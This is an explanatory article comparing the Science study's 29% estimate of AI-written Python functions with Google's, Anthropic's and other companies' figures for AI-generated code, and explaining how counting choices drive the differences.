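# How much code does AI write? The 29% estimate in Science and the companies' own figures

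## The figures and what it takes to compare them

The AI share of code is the fraction of a body of new code that is counted as written by AI. Researchers estimate it from public code, while software companies report it for their own private code. Three figures from 2026 differ widely.

In January, Simone Daniotti, Johannes Wachs, Xiangnan Feng and Frank Neffke, a team led from the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, published *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) in the journal *Science*. They estimated that AI writes 29% of the functions (small, self-contained blocks of a program) that developers in the United States produce in the programming language Python. In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated 75% of the company's new code, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). In May, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself*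 that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its own software.

### How code gets into a project

Code is text containing instructions for a computer, which programmers write in a language such as Python. All the code for one piece of software is its codebase, which can range from a single file to many millions of lines. Programmers divide this code into functions, each with a name that other parts of the program can use to run it. In an online shop's software, for example, one function might take a price and a tax rate and return the total. Functions can be anywhere from a few lines to hundreds of lines long.

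Many people usually work on the same codebase at once, so each of them works on a copy. When a programmer finishes a sensible portion of work, she records it as a commit, a set of changes with an author, a date and usually a short note on what the changes do. The commit doesn't yet change the shared version of the project. She first proposes her commits to the team, and a colleague reviews them, which means reading them, looking for mistakes and perhaps sending them back. Once the reviewer is satisfied, someone merges the changes, or accepts them into the shared version. In a company, merged code may then go into production, where it runs in the products that customers use. Small projects often skip most of these steps, and a person working alone may commit straight to the only version.

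AI's share of code can differ depending on whether it is measured when the code is written, committed or merged, because some code is deleted between these stages. For example, a programmer might write a hundred lines, delete sixty before committing anything, and lose ten more in review. The *Science* estimate is based on commits, while Anthropic counts merged code.

A commit's author field names the person or account that recorded the change, which may not be who wrote the code. If an engineer asks an AI for forty lines and commits them under her own name, the project's history looks the same as if she had typed them herself. Both people and AI now review code, too. At Anthropic, a version of Claude automatically checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge.

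### Public projects and company code

GitHub is a website that stores codebases with their full commit history. In the Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, Daniotti calls it the largest platform of its kind in the world. According to Anthropic, GitHub received roughly one billion commits in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by the middle of 2026.

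Anyone can read the code of a public project on GitHub and see who changed what and when. Most such projects are open source, meaning that their owners also let others reuse the code, and strangers can propose improvements. Contributors include students doing their first exercises and professionals doing paid work, and some projects are libraries that thousands of companies depend on. Public projects appeal to researchers because they provide years of dated commits from a very large number of people, free to download.

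A company's code is normally private. Its employees write, commit, review and merge code much as programmers on public projects do, but outsiders cannot see any of it. GitHub hosts private projects too, so a project on GitHub is not necessarily public. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) described private projects as "walled-off" in *Who is using AI to code?*, the preprint of the *Science* paper. When they converted their estimate into a dollar value for the American economy, they had to assume that programmers inside companies use AI about as much as programmers on open-source projects do, because they had no data from private projects to check this.

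Another team could collect the same public commits and repeat the *Science* estimate, but nobody outside Google or Anthropic can repeat those companies' counts. However, a company can keep records that GitHub's public history lacks, such as logs of which tool produced which line. The *Science* study had to infer that from the code alone.

### Autocomplete, chatbots and agents

AI enters code by several routes, and they leave very different amounts of the writing to the programmer.

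With autocomplete, a programmer types in her editor while a tool suggests the rest of the line or the next few lines. She accepts a suggestion with a keystroke or ignores it and keeps typing. GitHub Copilot, which first appeared in 2021, began as a tool of this kind. It is hard to say who wrote a function produced this way, because it can contain half a line from her, two lines from the tool, and a name she changed because the tool picked a poor one.

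A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs in a separate window from the code editor. The programmer describes what she wants in ordinary English, copies the code it returns into her editor and adjusts it until it fits. Anthropic says its own staff worked this way from 2023 to 2025 and describes the results as short snippets. Nothing in the pasted code shows where it came from.

A coding agent needs much less from the programmer, who sets the task and judges the result. The agent takes an instruction ("the export button fails on large files, fix it"), reads the codebase, edits the files, runs the program, checks the errors and tries again, over many steps. According to Anthropic, agents at first wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes whole files, and can now also run the code and hand hours of work to other agents. Pichai described something similar at Google, where, Semafor reported, engineers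 now supervise autonomous teams of agents instead of giving an AI one prompt after another.

Whoever calculates an AI share has to decide whether to count all of these or only some of them, and that is one of several choices they make.

### The five parts of an AI share

An AI share is the amount of AI-written code divided by the total amount of code under consideration. A complete statement of the share specifies what counts as AI-written, what counts as code, what unit it is measured in, whose code is included, and when they wrote it. An invented example shows how much each choice affects the share.

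Suppose a team merges 1,000 new lines of code in a month. A coding agent wrote 600 of them, and 250 came from the programmers' own editors. The last 150 are build-generated code, which a conventional software tool with no AI produced from a template. The simplest calculation gives an AI share of 60%.

In 100 of the 250 lines from the editors, the programmers accepted an autocomplete suggestion. If those lines count as AI-written, the share rises to 70%. Some counts are broader still. Sonar, a company that makes tools for checking code, asked programmers how much of their code AI had "generated or significantly assisted". The average answer for 2025 was 42%, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). "Assisted" could include an entire function that a person typed after a chatbot had explained how to write it.

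The AI share depends on what counts as code. Neither a person nor an AI wrote the 150 build-generated lines. Leaving them out reduces the total to 850 lines and makes the share 71%. Suppose the team also had its agent write 500 lines of scripts that were used once to test an idea and never merged. If the total includes both these scripts and the build-generated lines, AI wrote 1,100 of 1,500 lines, or 73%.

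The unit matters because AI systems and people may divide their code differently. Suppose the agent's 600 lines form 12 long functions, the programmers' 250 lines form 18 short ones, and the build-generated lines contain no functions. The AI share of the same code, counted by function, is 12 out of 30, or 40%.

The share also depends on whose code is counted. If a second team in the same company also merged 1,000 lines that month and used no AI, the share for both teams together is 30%. Shares in real populations differ by as much. The Complexity Science Hub reports that the *Science* team, using one method for every country, found 29% in the United States and 12% in China.

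The date is the easiest part to get wrong, because people write the code at one time and somebody publishes the figure at another. In the same study, the American share rose from about 5% in 2022 to nearly 30% in the last quarter of 2024. The paper came out online on 22 January 2026, and its abstract uses the word "currently" for the 29%, but the estimate describes code from about a year earlier. The Complexity Science Hub dates the figure to the end of 2024 in one place and to early 2025 in another. The *Science* paper and Pichai's statement were published three months apart, but the code they describe is closer to sixteen months apart.

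So the same invented month yields 30%, 40%, 60%, 70%, 71% or 73% without any counting error. Some percentages that circulate alongside these measure how many developers use AI, not how much code it writes. EconoTimes cites a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 51% of professional developers said they used AI tools every day. A developer can use AI daily for a tenth of her code or for nearly all of it.

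This table lists the five parts of each of the three headline figures, as far as their sources give them. The classifier in the first column is a model trained to tell from the code itself whether a human or an AI wrote it.

| | *Science* study | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share | 29% | 75% | More than 80% |
| What counts as AI-written | Functions that a classifier identifies as AI-written, after a correction for its errors | "AI-generated"; rule not stated | Lines that the company can attribute to Claude |
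| What counts as code | New or largely rewritten Python functions in open-source projects on GitHub | "New code"; otherwise not stated | Code merged to production, including build-generated code |
| Unit | Function | Not stated | Line |
| Whose code | Developers who give a US location on GitHub | Google's | Anthropic's |
| Date of the code | End of 2024 | Not stated; Pichai gave the figure in April 2026 | May 2026 |

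Google's column has the least detail. EconoTimes adds that engineers approve the code before it counts, so the figure is measured at some point after review, but it doesn't specify whether Google counts lines, functions or whole changes. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that in October Pichai considered the percentage no longer relevant at Google, so the company may never publish a fuller definition.

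### The tempting argument

Someone who sees the three percentages without the table will probably assume that they all measure how much new code AI writes. Since that share can't be 29%, 75% and more than 80% at once, they would conclude that at least one of the figures is wrong.

People then usually argue about which figure is wrong, and there are reasons to doubt both sides. Google and Anthropic sell AI systems that write code, so a high number helps them advertise, and outsiders can't check it. The *Science* team has nothing to sell, but its classifier can miss AI-written code. If it missed enough, and the correction for its errors was too small, 29% would be too low. Readers who distrust companies will accept the 29% and reject the other figures, while those who work with coding agents all day may do the opposite. Others might choose a number in between, about 60%.

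All three of these readers start from the same two premises, that the figures measure the same thing and that they disagree. If both are true, there must be a mistake somewhere. Reading the three numbers is enough to confirm that they disagree. Testing whether they measure the same thing requires taking each part of the fraction separately and finding out how much it changes the result, using counts from real code where they exist.

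## How the Science study arrived at 29%

Of the three headline figures, only the 29% comes with a method that outsiders can follow from raw data to result. The researchers did not observe anyone using an AI tool, and GitHub has no public record of which lines came from one. They therefore collected a very large amount of code, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in it, and corrected the classifier's count for errors. Each step also narrows what the 29% is a percentage of.

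### Finding the developers

The researchers assigned developers to countries using the locations on their GitHub profiles. Because people move, enter jokes or leave the field blank, the researchers compared the number of users they found in each country with counts based on internet addresses, and the two matched closely. This suggests that the country counts are sound, but the 29% excludes developers who left the field blank, who may use AI at a different rate.

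For the United States, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) collected the work of all 100,097 American developers they found in open-source Python projects. To limit the amount of computing needed, they randomly picked 2,000 developers from each of China, France, Germany, India and Russia for each year from 2019 to 2024. Those samples add up to 60,000, which brings the total to the 160,097 developers in the paper's abstract.

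The team then downloaded the projects and extracted 31 million commits from the start of 2019 to the end of 2024. The first two years are a useful baseline because they predate GitHub Copilot, when hardly anyone could have had an AI write a function. If a classifier labels code from those years as AI-written, the label is almost certainly a mistake.

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, used a larger sample of 80 million commits and put the American share at 30.1%. The figures in *Science* replace the earlier ones.

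### Keeping only new functions

A commit can change as little as one comma or as much as a whole folder of files. The team counted only functions, partly because a classifier needs enough text to judge. A line such as "return total" looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it, but a fifteen-line function contains choices about names, order, layout and comments that may show which one did.

Many commits alter functions that already exist, though. If a developer in 2024 corrected one line of a forty-line function from 2016 and the team counted it as a 2024 function, that year's total would include a human-written function that was nearly all eight years old. To avoid this, the researchers dropped functions that a commit had changed only slightly. As they described the rule before publication, they kept a function if the commit changed more than 80% of its lines. A new function always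 passes, since all its lines are new, but an old function of ten lines passes only if the commit changes at least nine of them.

About 5 million functions from the 31 million commits passed this filter, so at least 26 million commits, more than four in five, contributed none. Whatever those commits contained, such as small repairs, settings, documentation or code outside any function, doesn't affect the 29%. A three-line bug fix, for example, doesn't change the estimate whether a coding agent or a person wrote it.

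AI may have written a larger share of these small changes than of whole functions, because autocomplete is good at finishing single lines, or a smaller share, because people often ask a chatbot for a complete function. So 29% could be too low or too high as a share of all the Python code in these projects.

Every function that passes the filter counts once, so a four-line function counts as much as a 200-line one, and a developer who wrote fifty functions counts fifty times as much as a developer who wrote one.

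### Teaching a classifier to recognise AI code

A classifier learns from examples with known answers, so the team needed one set of functions that people had certainly written and another that AI had certainly written.

Most of the human-written examples were GitHub functions from 2018, which the researchers could safely treat as human work because no AI model could write useful code then. But programming habits change, and a classifier trained only on old human code and recent AI code might learn to tell old from new, and so label modern human code as AI-written. The team therefore added human-written functions from 2022 and 2024, taken from the HumanEval datasets, which are programming exercises used to test whether AI models write correct code.

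To build the AI set, the team asked a large language model (an AI system that produces text or code, such as the ones behind ChatGPT) to describe in English what each human-written function did, what input it took and what it returned. The team then gave only this description to another language model, which wrote a function to match.

For the online shop's function that adds tax to a price, the describing model might write "takes a price and a tax rate, both numbers, and returns the price with the tax added". The writing model gets only that sentence, so it has to choose its own variable names, layout and comments. The result is two functions that do the same job, one written by a person and one by an AI.

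Pairing the functions keeps the classifier from relying on differences in subject. If the human functions mostly handled web pages and the AI functions mostly sorted lists, it could separate the two sets without learning anything about style. The writing model is not shown the original code because it would probably keep much of the structure and some of the names. The classifier would then train on AI code that still contained a good deal of human code.

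The weakness of this training set is that a model wrote each of the AI functions in one go, from a complete description, and nobody edited the result. Much of the AI code on GitHub in 2024 was instead a mix of human and AI work, in which programmers had accepted some suggestions or reworked pasted blocks. The classifier still has to label each mixed function as either AI or human. Daniotti and colleagues' wording reflects this difficulty. Their abstract describes AI as "writing" 29% of functions, but their longer summary for the print edition describes the same functions as "produced with substantial AI support", which is the safer description.

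### How the classifier reads a function

The team built its classifier on GraphCodeBERT, a language model that other researchers had trained on large amounts of code. GraphCodeBERT turns a function into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and gives similar functions similar vectors.

To do this, GraphCodeBERT uses the sequence of tokens, which are the names, symbols and fragments of words that make up the text of the code. It also uses the comments, which are notes in ordinary language that programmers leave for each other and the computer ignores. Finally, it uses the data flow, a map of where the value of each variable comes from. In the tax example, the total depends on the price and the tax rate, whatever the programmer names these variables.

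The team added a final layer that converts the vector into a probability that an AI wrote the function. During training, a program compares this probability with the right answer and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error, going through all the examples several times. The researchers limited the model's input to 512 tokens, so it classifies longer functions by their beginning.

The classifier found its own patterns, without being given a rule such as "AI writes more comments", and its output doesn't include an explanation of them. The researchers can measure how often it is right, but they can't justify its label for a particular function by pointing to the line that showed AI wrote it.

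### Testing it

Daniotti and colleagues held back some of their labelled functions during training and tested the classifier on them. They report a score of 0.96 on ROC AUC, a standard measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. A score of 0.96 means that, given one AI-written and one human-written function chosen at random, the classifier will assign the AI-written one a higher probability of being AI-written about 96 times in 100. They also report an average true positive rate of 0.95, which suggests that the classifier recognised roughly 95% of the AI-written functions in the test.

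These are good scores, but the test functions came from the same sources as the training functions. Code on GitHub comes from other models, other prompts and people with other habits, so the researchers ran two further checks to see how accurate the classifier would be on such code.

One check used code from newer language models. The study's public data files, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), include scores for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. These models came too late to have written the code in the study, but the check is still useful. American developers in 2024 could choose from several companies' models, whereas the team, before publication, described generating its training functions with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, all from OpenAI. A classifier that recognises code from Claude and DeepSeek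 without having trained on it has probably learned more than OpenAI's style.

For the other check, the team tested the classifier on code that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written in WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Real users ask for code in many ways, often vaguely or with part of their own program pasted in, so their requests are closer to how AI code reaches GitHub than neat descriptions written by another model. The check still leaves out any edits a developer may make to the code before committing it.

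The authors report that the classifier passed both checks, though with somewhat lower accuracy than on the original test. Retraining it on code from the newer models improved the results. This matters for repeating the study on later code, because detectors tend to get worse as new models replace the ones they were trained on. The drop in accuracy on real conversations matters more for the 29% estimate, because the final calculation depends on the classifier's error rate.

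### Correcting for its mistakes

A classifier can miss a function that an AI wrote or wrongly flag one that a person wrote. Its true positive rate is the fraction of AI-written functions it flags, and its false positive rate is the fraction of human-written functions it flags.

The two kinds of mistake usually don't cancel out. In 2019, humans wrote nearly all code, so almost all of a classifier's mistakes would have been false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 8% of human-written functions, a simple count would put AI's share of code at about 8%, even though the tools didn't exist yet.

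The researchers know from their labelled functions roughly how often the classifier makes each mistake, so they can work backwards from what it flagged to what the AI share must have been. The flagged functions are a mixture of AI functions that it caught and human functions that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = (true positive rate × AI share) + (false positive rate × human share)

Every function in this calculation is either AI-written or human-written, so the human share is 1 minus the AI share. Putting that into the equation and collecting the terms gives:

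flagged share = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × AI share

The AI share is the only unknown. Solving for it gives the formula that the team used:

**estimated AI share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)**

The main text of the *Science* article doesn't give a false positive rate, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose the classifier correctly flags 90% of AI-written functions, wrongly flags 8% of human-written ones, and flags 31.8% of all functions. The estimated AI share is then (31.8 − 8) / (90 − 8) = 23.8 / 82, or about 29%.

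Suppose an AI wrote 290 of 1,000 functions and people wrote the other 710. The classifier correctly flags 261 of the AI-written functions and mistakenly flags 57 of the human-written ones. In total, it flags 318 functions, or 31.8%, and people wrote almost a fifth of those.

The size of the correction depends on how much AI code there is. With the same invented rates, the classifier would give these results:

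| True AI share | Share the classifier flags |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8% |
| 5% | 12.1% |
| 29% | 31.8% |
| 80% | 73.6% |

The uncorrected count is too high when AI code is rare, because false alarms outnumber the AI-written functions that the classifier misses. If the true share is 5%, the uncorrected count is more than double that. As AI code becomes common, misses come to outnumber false alarms, and the count is too low. Without the correction, the growth of AI code would therefore look slower than it was.

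The correction's accuracy depends on the two error rates, which the team measured on labelled functions rather than on the code it wanted to study. If the classifier caught only 80% of the AI functions on GitHub, because people edit them, while the formula still used 90%, the 31.8% would correspond to a true share of 33%, not 29%. If instead human style had drifted by 2024 so that the classifier wrongly flagged 12% of human functions rather than 8%, the true share would be about 25%.

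Mistakes of this size would move the estimate by only a few points. For the real share to be close to Google's 75%, the classifier would have to be far worse on real code than in the test. If the false positive rate stayed the same, the gap between the true and false positive rates would have to shrink to 29/75, or about 39%, of its measured size. In the invented example, the classifier would have to catch only 40% of AI functions instead of 90%. Such a large drop is hard to reconcile with accuracy that fell only "somewhat" on real conversations.

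The formula works for large groups but not for individuals. With the same invented rates, a developer who wrote eight functions, none of which the classifier flagged, would get an AI share of minus 10%. Such errors average out across the many functions written in a country.

Outsiders can check much of this. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* includes a set of labelled functions with the classifier's prediction for each, so anyone can count the classifier's mistakes. It also includes the estimated AI share of individual functions, with dates and disguised user names, and yearly estimates for each country with margins of error. It leaves out the projects themselves for copyright reasons, so anyone who wanted to run a different classifier on the same commits would have to download them again.

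### What the team found

The American share rose from about 5% in 2022 to 29% at the end of 2024. Daniotti and colleagues found abrupt increases after the release of the GitHub Copilot preview, ChatGPT, and GPT-4 and similar models.

These jumps are some of the best evidence that the classifier detects AI. It had no information about when ChatGPT came out. If it were responding to something else, such as a slow change in how people name their variables, its estimates should have drifted upwards with little relation to product launches. The jumps are weaker evidence that the level is right, since a classifier that consistently undercounted AI functions would show smaller increases at the same times.

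The other five countries were all behind the United States:

| Country | AI share of new Python functions, end of 2024 | Developers studied |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 29% | 100,097 in total |
| France | 24% | 2,000 for each year |
| Germany | 23% | 2,000 for each year |
| India | 20% | 2,000 for each year |
| Russia | 15% | 2,000 for each year |
| China | 12% | 2,000 for each year |

The order of France and Germany is uncertain. The Complexity Science Hub's press release gives France 24% and Germany 23%, but the authors' summary for the print edition reverses the figures. The article's text gives "23/24%" for "Germany and France", which matches the press release. With samples of this size, a one-point difference means little.

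India started late but caught up quickly from 2023. The authors suggest that developers in China and Russia had more trouble accessing the tools. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic block access from both countries, and domestic censorship also limits use, although many people get around both barriers with VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The Chinese figure also predates the spread of DeepSeek's models, and co-author Johannes Wachs expected those models to narrow the gap quickly.

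In the United States, developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code in 2024, while those who had been there longest used it for 27%. The study measures experience as years since a person's first activity on GitHub, so a programmer who spent fifteen years at a bank before opening an account counts as a beginner. If AI use does fall with experience, these misclassified veterans probably make the difference look smaller than it is.

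The pattern agrees with earlier surveys, in which people at the start of their careers also reported using AI more. Unlike most earlier work, the study found no difference between men and women, although the team had to guess each developer's gender from a first name. The researchers also used the shares to estimate how AI affects the amount developers produce, and associated a 29% share with 3.6% more commits.

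### What "currently" means

The word "currently" in the abstract refers to the end of 2024. The press release also mentions early 2025, but the commits in the study run only to the end of 2024, and the article gives that date when it reports the 29% in its results.

The word "currently" made more sense when the authors submitted the article on 19 June 2025, because their newest data was then less than six months old. *Science* accepted the article on 29 December, and by the time it was published the data was almost thirteen months old.

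The American share had been rising by two or three percentage points a quarter, so confusing the end of 2024 with early 2025 makes a difference of a few points at most. Reading "currently" as January 2026 is a bigger mistake because it ignores a year of growth, which would have added roughly ten points at the earlier pace. Frank Neffke, another co-author, expected the economic impact of AI coding to have increased since the analysis.

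### The limits the authors acknowledge

Daniotti and colleagues studied only Python, and they acknowledge that developers may use AI more or less in other languages. When estimating the economic value of AI code, they put Python's share of the code on GitHub at about 17%, so the 29% directly describes a minority of the code even on GitHub.

They also studied only open-source projects. They point out that most commercial software relies on open-source code, and that developers use GitHub to collaborate and build professional reputations, which ties it to paid work. These are good reasons to study the code on GitHub, but they don't show that companies' private code has the same AI share. Their more direct argument is that their estimate is similar to the shares Microsoft and Amazon had reported.

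The 12% estimate for China leaves out the work of the many Chinese programmers who use Gitee, a domestic alternative to GitHub. Chinese developers who use GitHub may have better access to foreign websites, and so to foreign AI tools, in which case 12% would be too high for the country as a whole. They may also differ in ways that make the figure too low. The authors say only that the estimate could be distorted, and they would like the study extended to more countries at different income levels.

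The researchers say they did not examine how one developer's use of AI affects the people she works with, how firms differ in what they get from it, or how good the code is. A function that the classifier flags adds the same amount to the 29% whether it is excellent, full of bugs, or replaced a week later.

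## What Google, Anthropic and other companies count

A software company can count AI-written code from its own tools' logs, so it doesn't need a classifier. But outsiders learn only what the company discloses, which is often a percentage given in a speech without the rule for counting. Google has published a counting rule once, for a figure other than the 75% figure. Anthropic has published part of one in a footnote.

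### Google's formula from 2024

In June 2024, two engineers who work on Google's internal programming tools described how they measured AI's contribution. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported that autocomplete was supplying 50% of the characters in the code that Google's engineers wrote. They calculated it like this:

**AI share = accepted characters / (accepted characters + typed characters)**

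Accepted characters come from AI suggestions that engineers accepted, and typed characters are those they entered by hand. A share of 50% means that engineers accepted as many characters as they typed.

The formula leaves out anything an engineer copies and pastes. Suppose she types 120 characters of the online shop's tax function, accepts suggestions containing another 180, and pastes in 300 from a different file. The formula gives 180 / 300, or 60%. If the total included the pasted characters, the share would be 180 / 600, or 30%.

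Leaving out pastes made sense because the two engineers wanted to know how much autocomplete helped people as they wrote. They described the percentage of new characters as a rough measure of impact. But the formula also leaves out code pasted from chatbots, which was one of the main ways AI code got into projects at the time. It counts that code as neither AI-written nor typed. Google had a separate AI feature that adjusted pasted code to fit its surroundings, which by a similar calculation produced about 2% of the code in the editor.

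The published definition also doesn't address deletion. If an engineer accepts a 100-character suggestion and then retypes most of it, all 100 characters may still count as accepted, in addition to the ones she typed to replace them. The formula counts characters entered in the editor, which may differ from the code that ends up in the shared version of the project.

Chandra and Tabachnyk also report that Google's engineers accepted 37% of the suggestions they saw, counting only those that stayed on the screen for more than three-quarters of a second while the engineer wasn't typing. People could easily mistake this acceptance rate for the share of code written by AI. But a tool that offered whole functions might have a low acceptance rate and still supply most of the code, because each accepted suggestion would be long.

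### The quarter that followed the half

On 29 October 2024, Pichai told investors on the quarterly earnings call of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI was generating more than a quarter of all new code at Google (McKenna, 2024, *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI*). He also said that engineers then reviewed and accepted this code, according to the economists Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*.

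Pichai's figure is about half the one that Google's engineers had published less than five months earlier. They had said the share was still growing, so it is very unlikely to have halved over the summer. He was almost certainly using a different calculation.

He didn't describe that calculation. If it differed from the June figure only in using a broader total, about half of Google's new code would have come from neither typing nor autocomplete. If engineers type 100 characters and accept 100, as in the June figure, the total would have to be 400 for the accepted characters to be a quarter of all new code. The other 200 would have to come from sources such as pastes or build-generated code.

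That could be true of a company with a lot of copied and build-generated code. But engineers may also have deleted many of the accepted characters before merging, or Google may have counted by line and treated a line as human-written if a person had typed any of it. These explanations could all be partly right.

Even the word "new" tends to get dropped. The headline of McKenna's article refers to a quarter of Google's code, while the article itself correctly refers to a quarter of its new code. The difference is large for a company with decades of old software. If a company has 100 million lines of code and adds 10 million in a year, a quarter of them from AI, then AI has written 2.5 million of 110 million lines, or a little over 2%.

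### From 25% to 75%

*Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Pichai put the figure at around 30% in April 2025. On 22 April 2026, in a blog post and at Cloud Next, Google's cloud computing conference, he said it was 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn. He described this code as AI-generated and approved by engineers.

| Date | Share | Where it comes from | Published rule |
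|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 50% of characters | Google engineers' blog post | Accepted characters divided by accepted plus typed characters |
| October 2024 | More than 25% of new code | Pichai, on an earnings call | None |
| April 2025 | Around 30% of new code | Pichai | None |
| Autumn 2025 | 50% of new code | Pichai, looking back in April 2026 | None |
| April 2026 | 75% of new code | Pichai, in a blog post and at Cloud Next | None |

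The first row doesn't belong in the same series as the others. Together, they would wrongly suggest that AI wrote half of Google's code in 2024, then a quarter, then half again. Pichai's four figures may all follow the same counting rule, but Google hasn't said so. Particle.news' *Google Says AI Now Generates 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that the company has not defined how it measures the 75%.

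Google may have changed its rule for counting AI-written code. In 2024, its engineers mainly used autocomplete, and the natural measure was the number of suggestions they accepted. An agent edits files itself, so Google has to count its work differently. It might count every line in a change the agent proposed, or only the lines that no engineer later altered. If Google adopted a rule like this partway through the series, the switch would account for some of the growth.

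The share rose by about 5 percentage points in the first six months, by about 20 in the next six or so, and by 25 between the autumn and April. Growth may have sped up because engineers were handing more of their work to agents, as Pichai says they were, or because Google had begun to count agents' work more generously. Most of the rise is probably real, since agents, unlike autocomplete, can write whole changes, but nobody outside Google can tell how much of it is.

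"Approved by engineers" could mean that an engineer pressed a key to accept half a line of autocomplete, or that an engineer read an agent's 400-line change and let it merge. The 2024 wording, in which engineers "accepted" the code, fits either meaning. By 2026 Pichai was talking about teams of agents, so "approved" more likely refers to review before merging.

News outlets have used their own verbs for Google's figure. The Decoder's headline reports Google's claim that 75 percent of its new code is now "written" by AI, while Particle.news says AI "drafts" the code. These shares would differ if engineers rewrote much of the AI's code. For example, AI could draft 75% of the code but have written only 60% of what was eventually merged.

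"New code" is vague too. According to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* (2026), engineers at Google use Gemini models to refactor and migrate code as well as to generate it. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, and migrating means adapting it to a different system or language. Both can produce thousands of changed lines from an existing program. Google doesn't say whether it counts those lines as new code.

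The 75% figure appears to be the last in the series. EconoTimes was still giving it as Google's current share on 21 October 2026. According to Fraga, Pichai no longer considers the percentage relevant, so Google tracks productivity and quality instead.

### Anthropic's two figures

Anthropic's leaders also began with loose estimates. In September 2025, chief executive Dario Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90 percent" of the code, a remark that Koren and colleagues quote. By that estimate, people wrote anywhere from 10 to 30 percent.

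*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026. Some later web pages date the report to September, which makes the figure look newer than it is.

Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated that Claude wrote 90% or more of the company's code. The figure of more than 80% is lower, according to a footnote, because their estimate included scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude.

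The two figures therefore cover different code. Engineers at an AI company need many small programs that never reach a product, such as scripts to plot the results of a training run, convert a folder of files, or test whether an idea works. They can hand these jobs to Claude with little risk, because a mistake wastes only a few minutes and no customer runs the code. If Claude writes nearly all of these programs, counting them raises its share of the total.

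Anthropic also arrived at the two figures differently. The 90% is an estimate, and the company hasn't published a calculation for it. The figure of more than 80% comes from an attribution pipeline, a system that uses records to determine which merged lines came from Claude. The company calls this result conservative, meaning more likely to be too low than too high, and gives two reasons.

One is that the pipeline can't identify some of the lines Claude wrote, so it counts them in the total without crediting them to Claude. Anthropic doesn't say which lines it misses, but code pasted from a chat window is a likely example, since nothing in it shows where it came from.

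The other reason is that the remaining lines include build-generated code and other material that no person wrote by hand, so subtracting 80% from 100% doesn't give the share of code that people at Anthropic still type.

A hypothetical example shows how much these two reasons could matter. Suppose Anthropic merges 1,000 lines in a month, and the pipeline attributes 810 of them to Claude. Of the other 190, Claude wrote 50 that the pipeline missed, conventional tools generated 60, and people typed 80.

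| Calculation | Claude's share |
|---|---|
| Attributed lines out of all merged lines | 810 / 1,000 = 81% |
| After adding the lines the pipeline missed | 860 / 1,000 = 86% |
| After also leaving out build-generated lines | 860 / 940 = 91% |

In this example, Claude wrote 91% of the code that either a person or Claude wrote, and the company would still report "more than 80%". The leaders' estimate could therefore be right for production code alone, without counting scripts. Anthropic doesn't say how many lines fall into each group, so the real numbers may be quite different.

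If the two reasons made no difference, scripts and experiments would have to account for the whole gap. Suppose Claude wrote 81% of production code and every line of the scripts. For its overall share to reach 90%, scripts would have to make up 47% of all the code. That is a lot, though not impossible at a company that runs experiments all day. If Claude's real share of production code were 86%, scripts would need to make up only 29%.

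Both of the company's reasons suggest that the figure is too low, and the footnote doesn't cover errors that would make it too high. For example, if Claude moves 300 human-written lines from one file to another, a simple pipeline might credit it with writing all 300. If an engineer corrects half of a line that Claude wrote, the pipeline has to attribute the line to one of them. Anthropic doesn't say what it does in such cases or how often the pipeline gets them wrong. The figure is probably conservative, as the company claims, but the published evidence for this covers only errors that would make it too low.

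The same uncertainty affects the starting point. Anthropic says that Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code. But its employees had been copying snippets from chatbots since 2023. If the pipeline doesn't detect pasted code, it would have missed most of what Claude contributed in those years, and the early share would be too low. An agent leaves much better records than a person pasting from a chat window, so some of the rise from a few percent to more than 80% may reflect better records, although most of it must come from the agent writing whole files.

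The estimates and the measured share can't be treated as a trend either. Comparing Amodei's range in September 2025 with "more than 80%" in May 2026 would suggest that Claude's share had barely changed or even fallen, while the company says its engineers were giving Claude increasingly long tasks. The later figure is lower than the top of the range because it excludes scripts and depends on attribution.

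Aixploria's *75% of Google's New Code Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) says that Anthropic reportedly writes nearly 100% of its code with AI assistance. This needn't contradict the other two figures for Anthropic, more than 80% and 90% or more, because "assistance", as in Sonar's survey, covers more than writing code.

### Microsoft, Snap and Meta

The figures for other large companies are less detailed. Aixploria puts the AI-written share of Microsoft's code at 20–30% as of April 2025. A counting system would produce a single number, so the range looks more like an executive's estimate.

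Snap, which makes Snapchat, reached 65% AI-generated code in April 2026, according to a report relayed by Semafor. It cut its planned headcount immediately afterwards. A company that is reducing its workforce has a reason to publicise a high AI share even if it doesn't sell coding tools, because the figure helps it explain to investors how it will manage with fewer people.

Meta has a target rather than a measurement. Semafor says the company was aiming for levels similar to Google's by the middle of 2026, which sounds like a goal for all of Meta's code. Aixploria describes a narrower target, under which selected teams were to use AI tools to produce more than 75% of the code they commit. That could again include code that engineers mostly wrote themselves.

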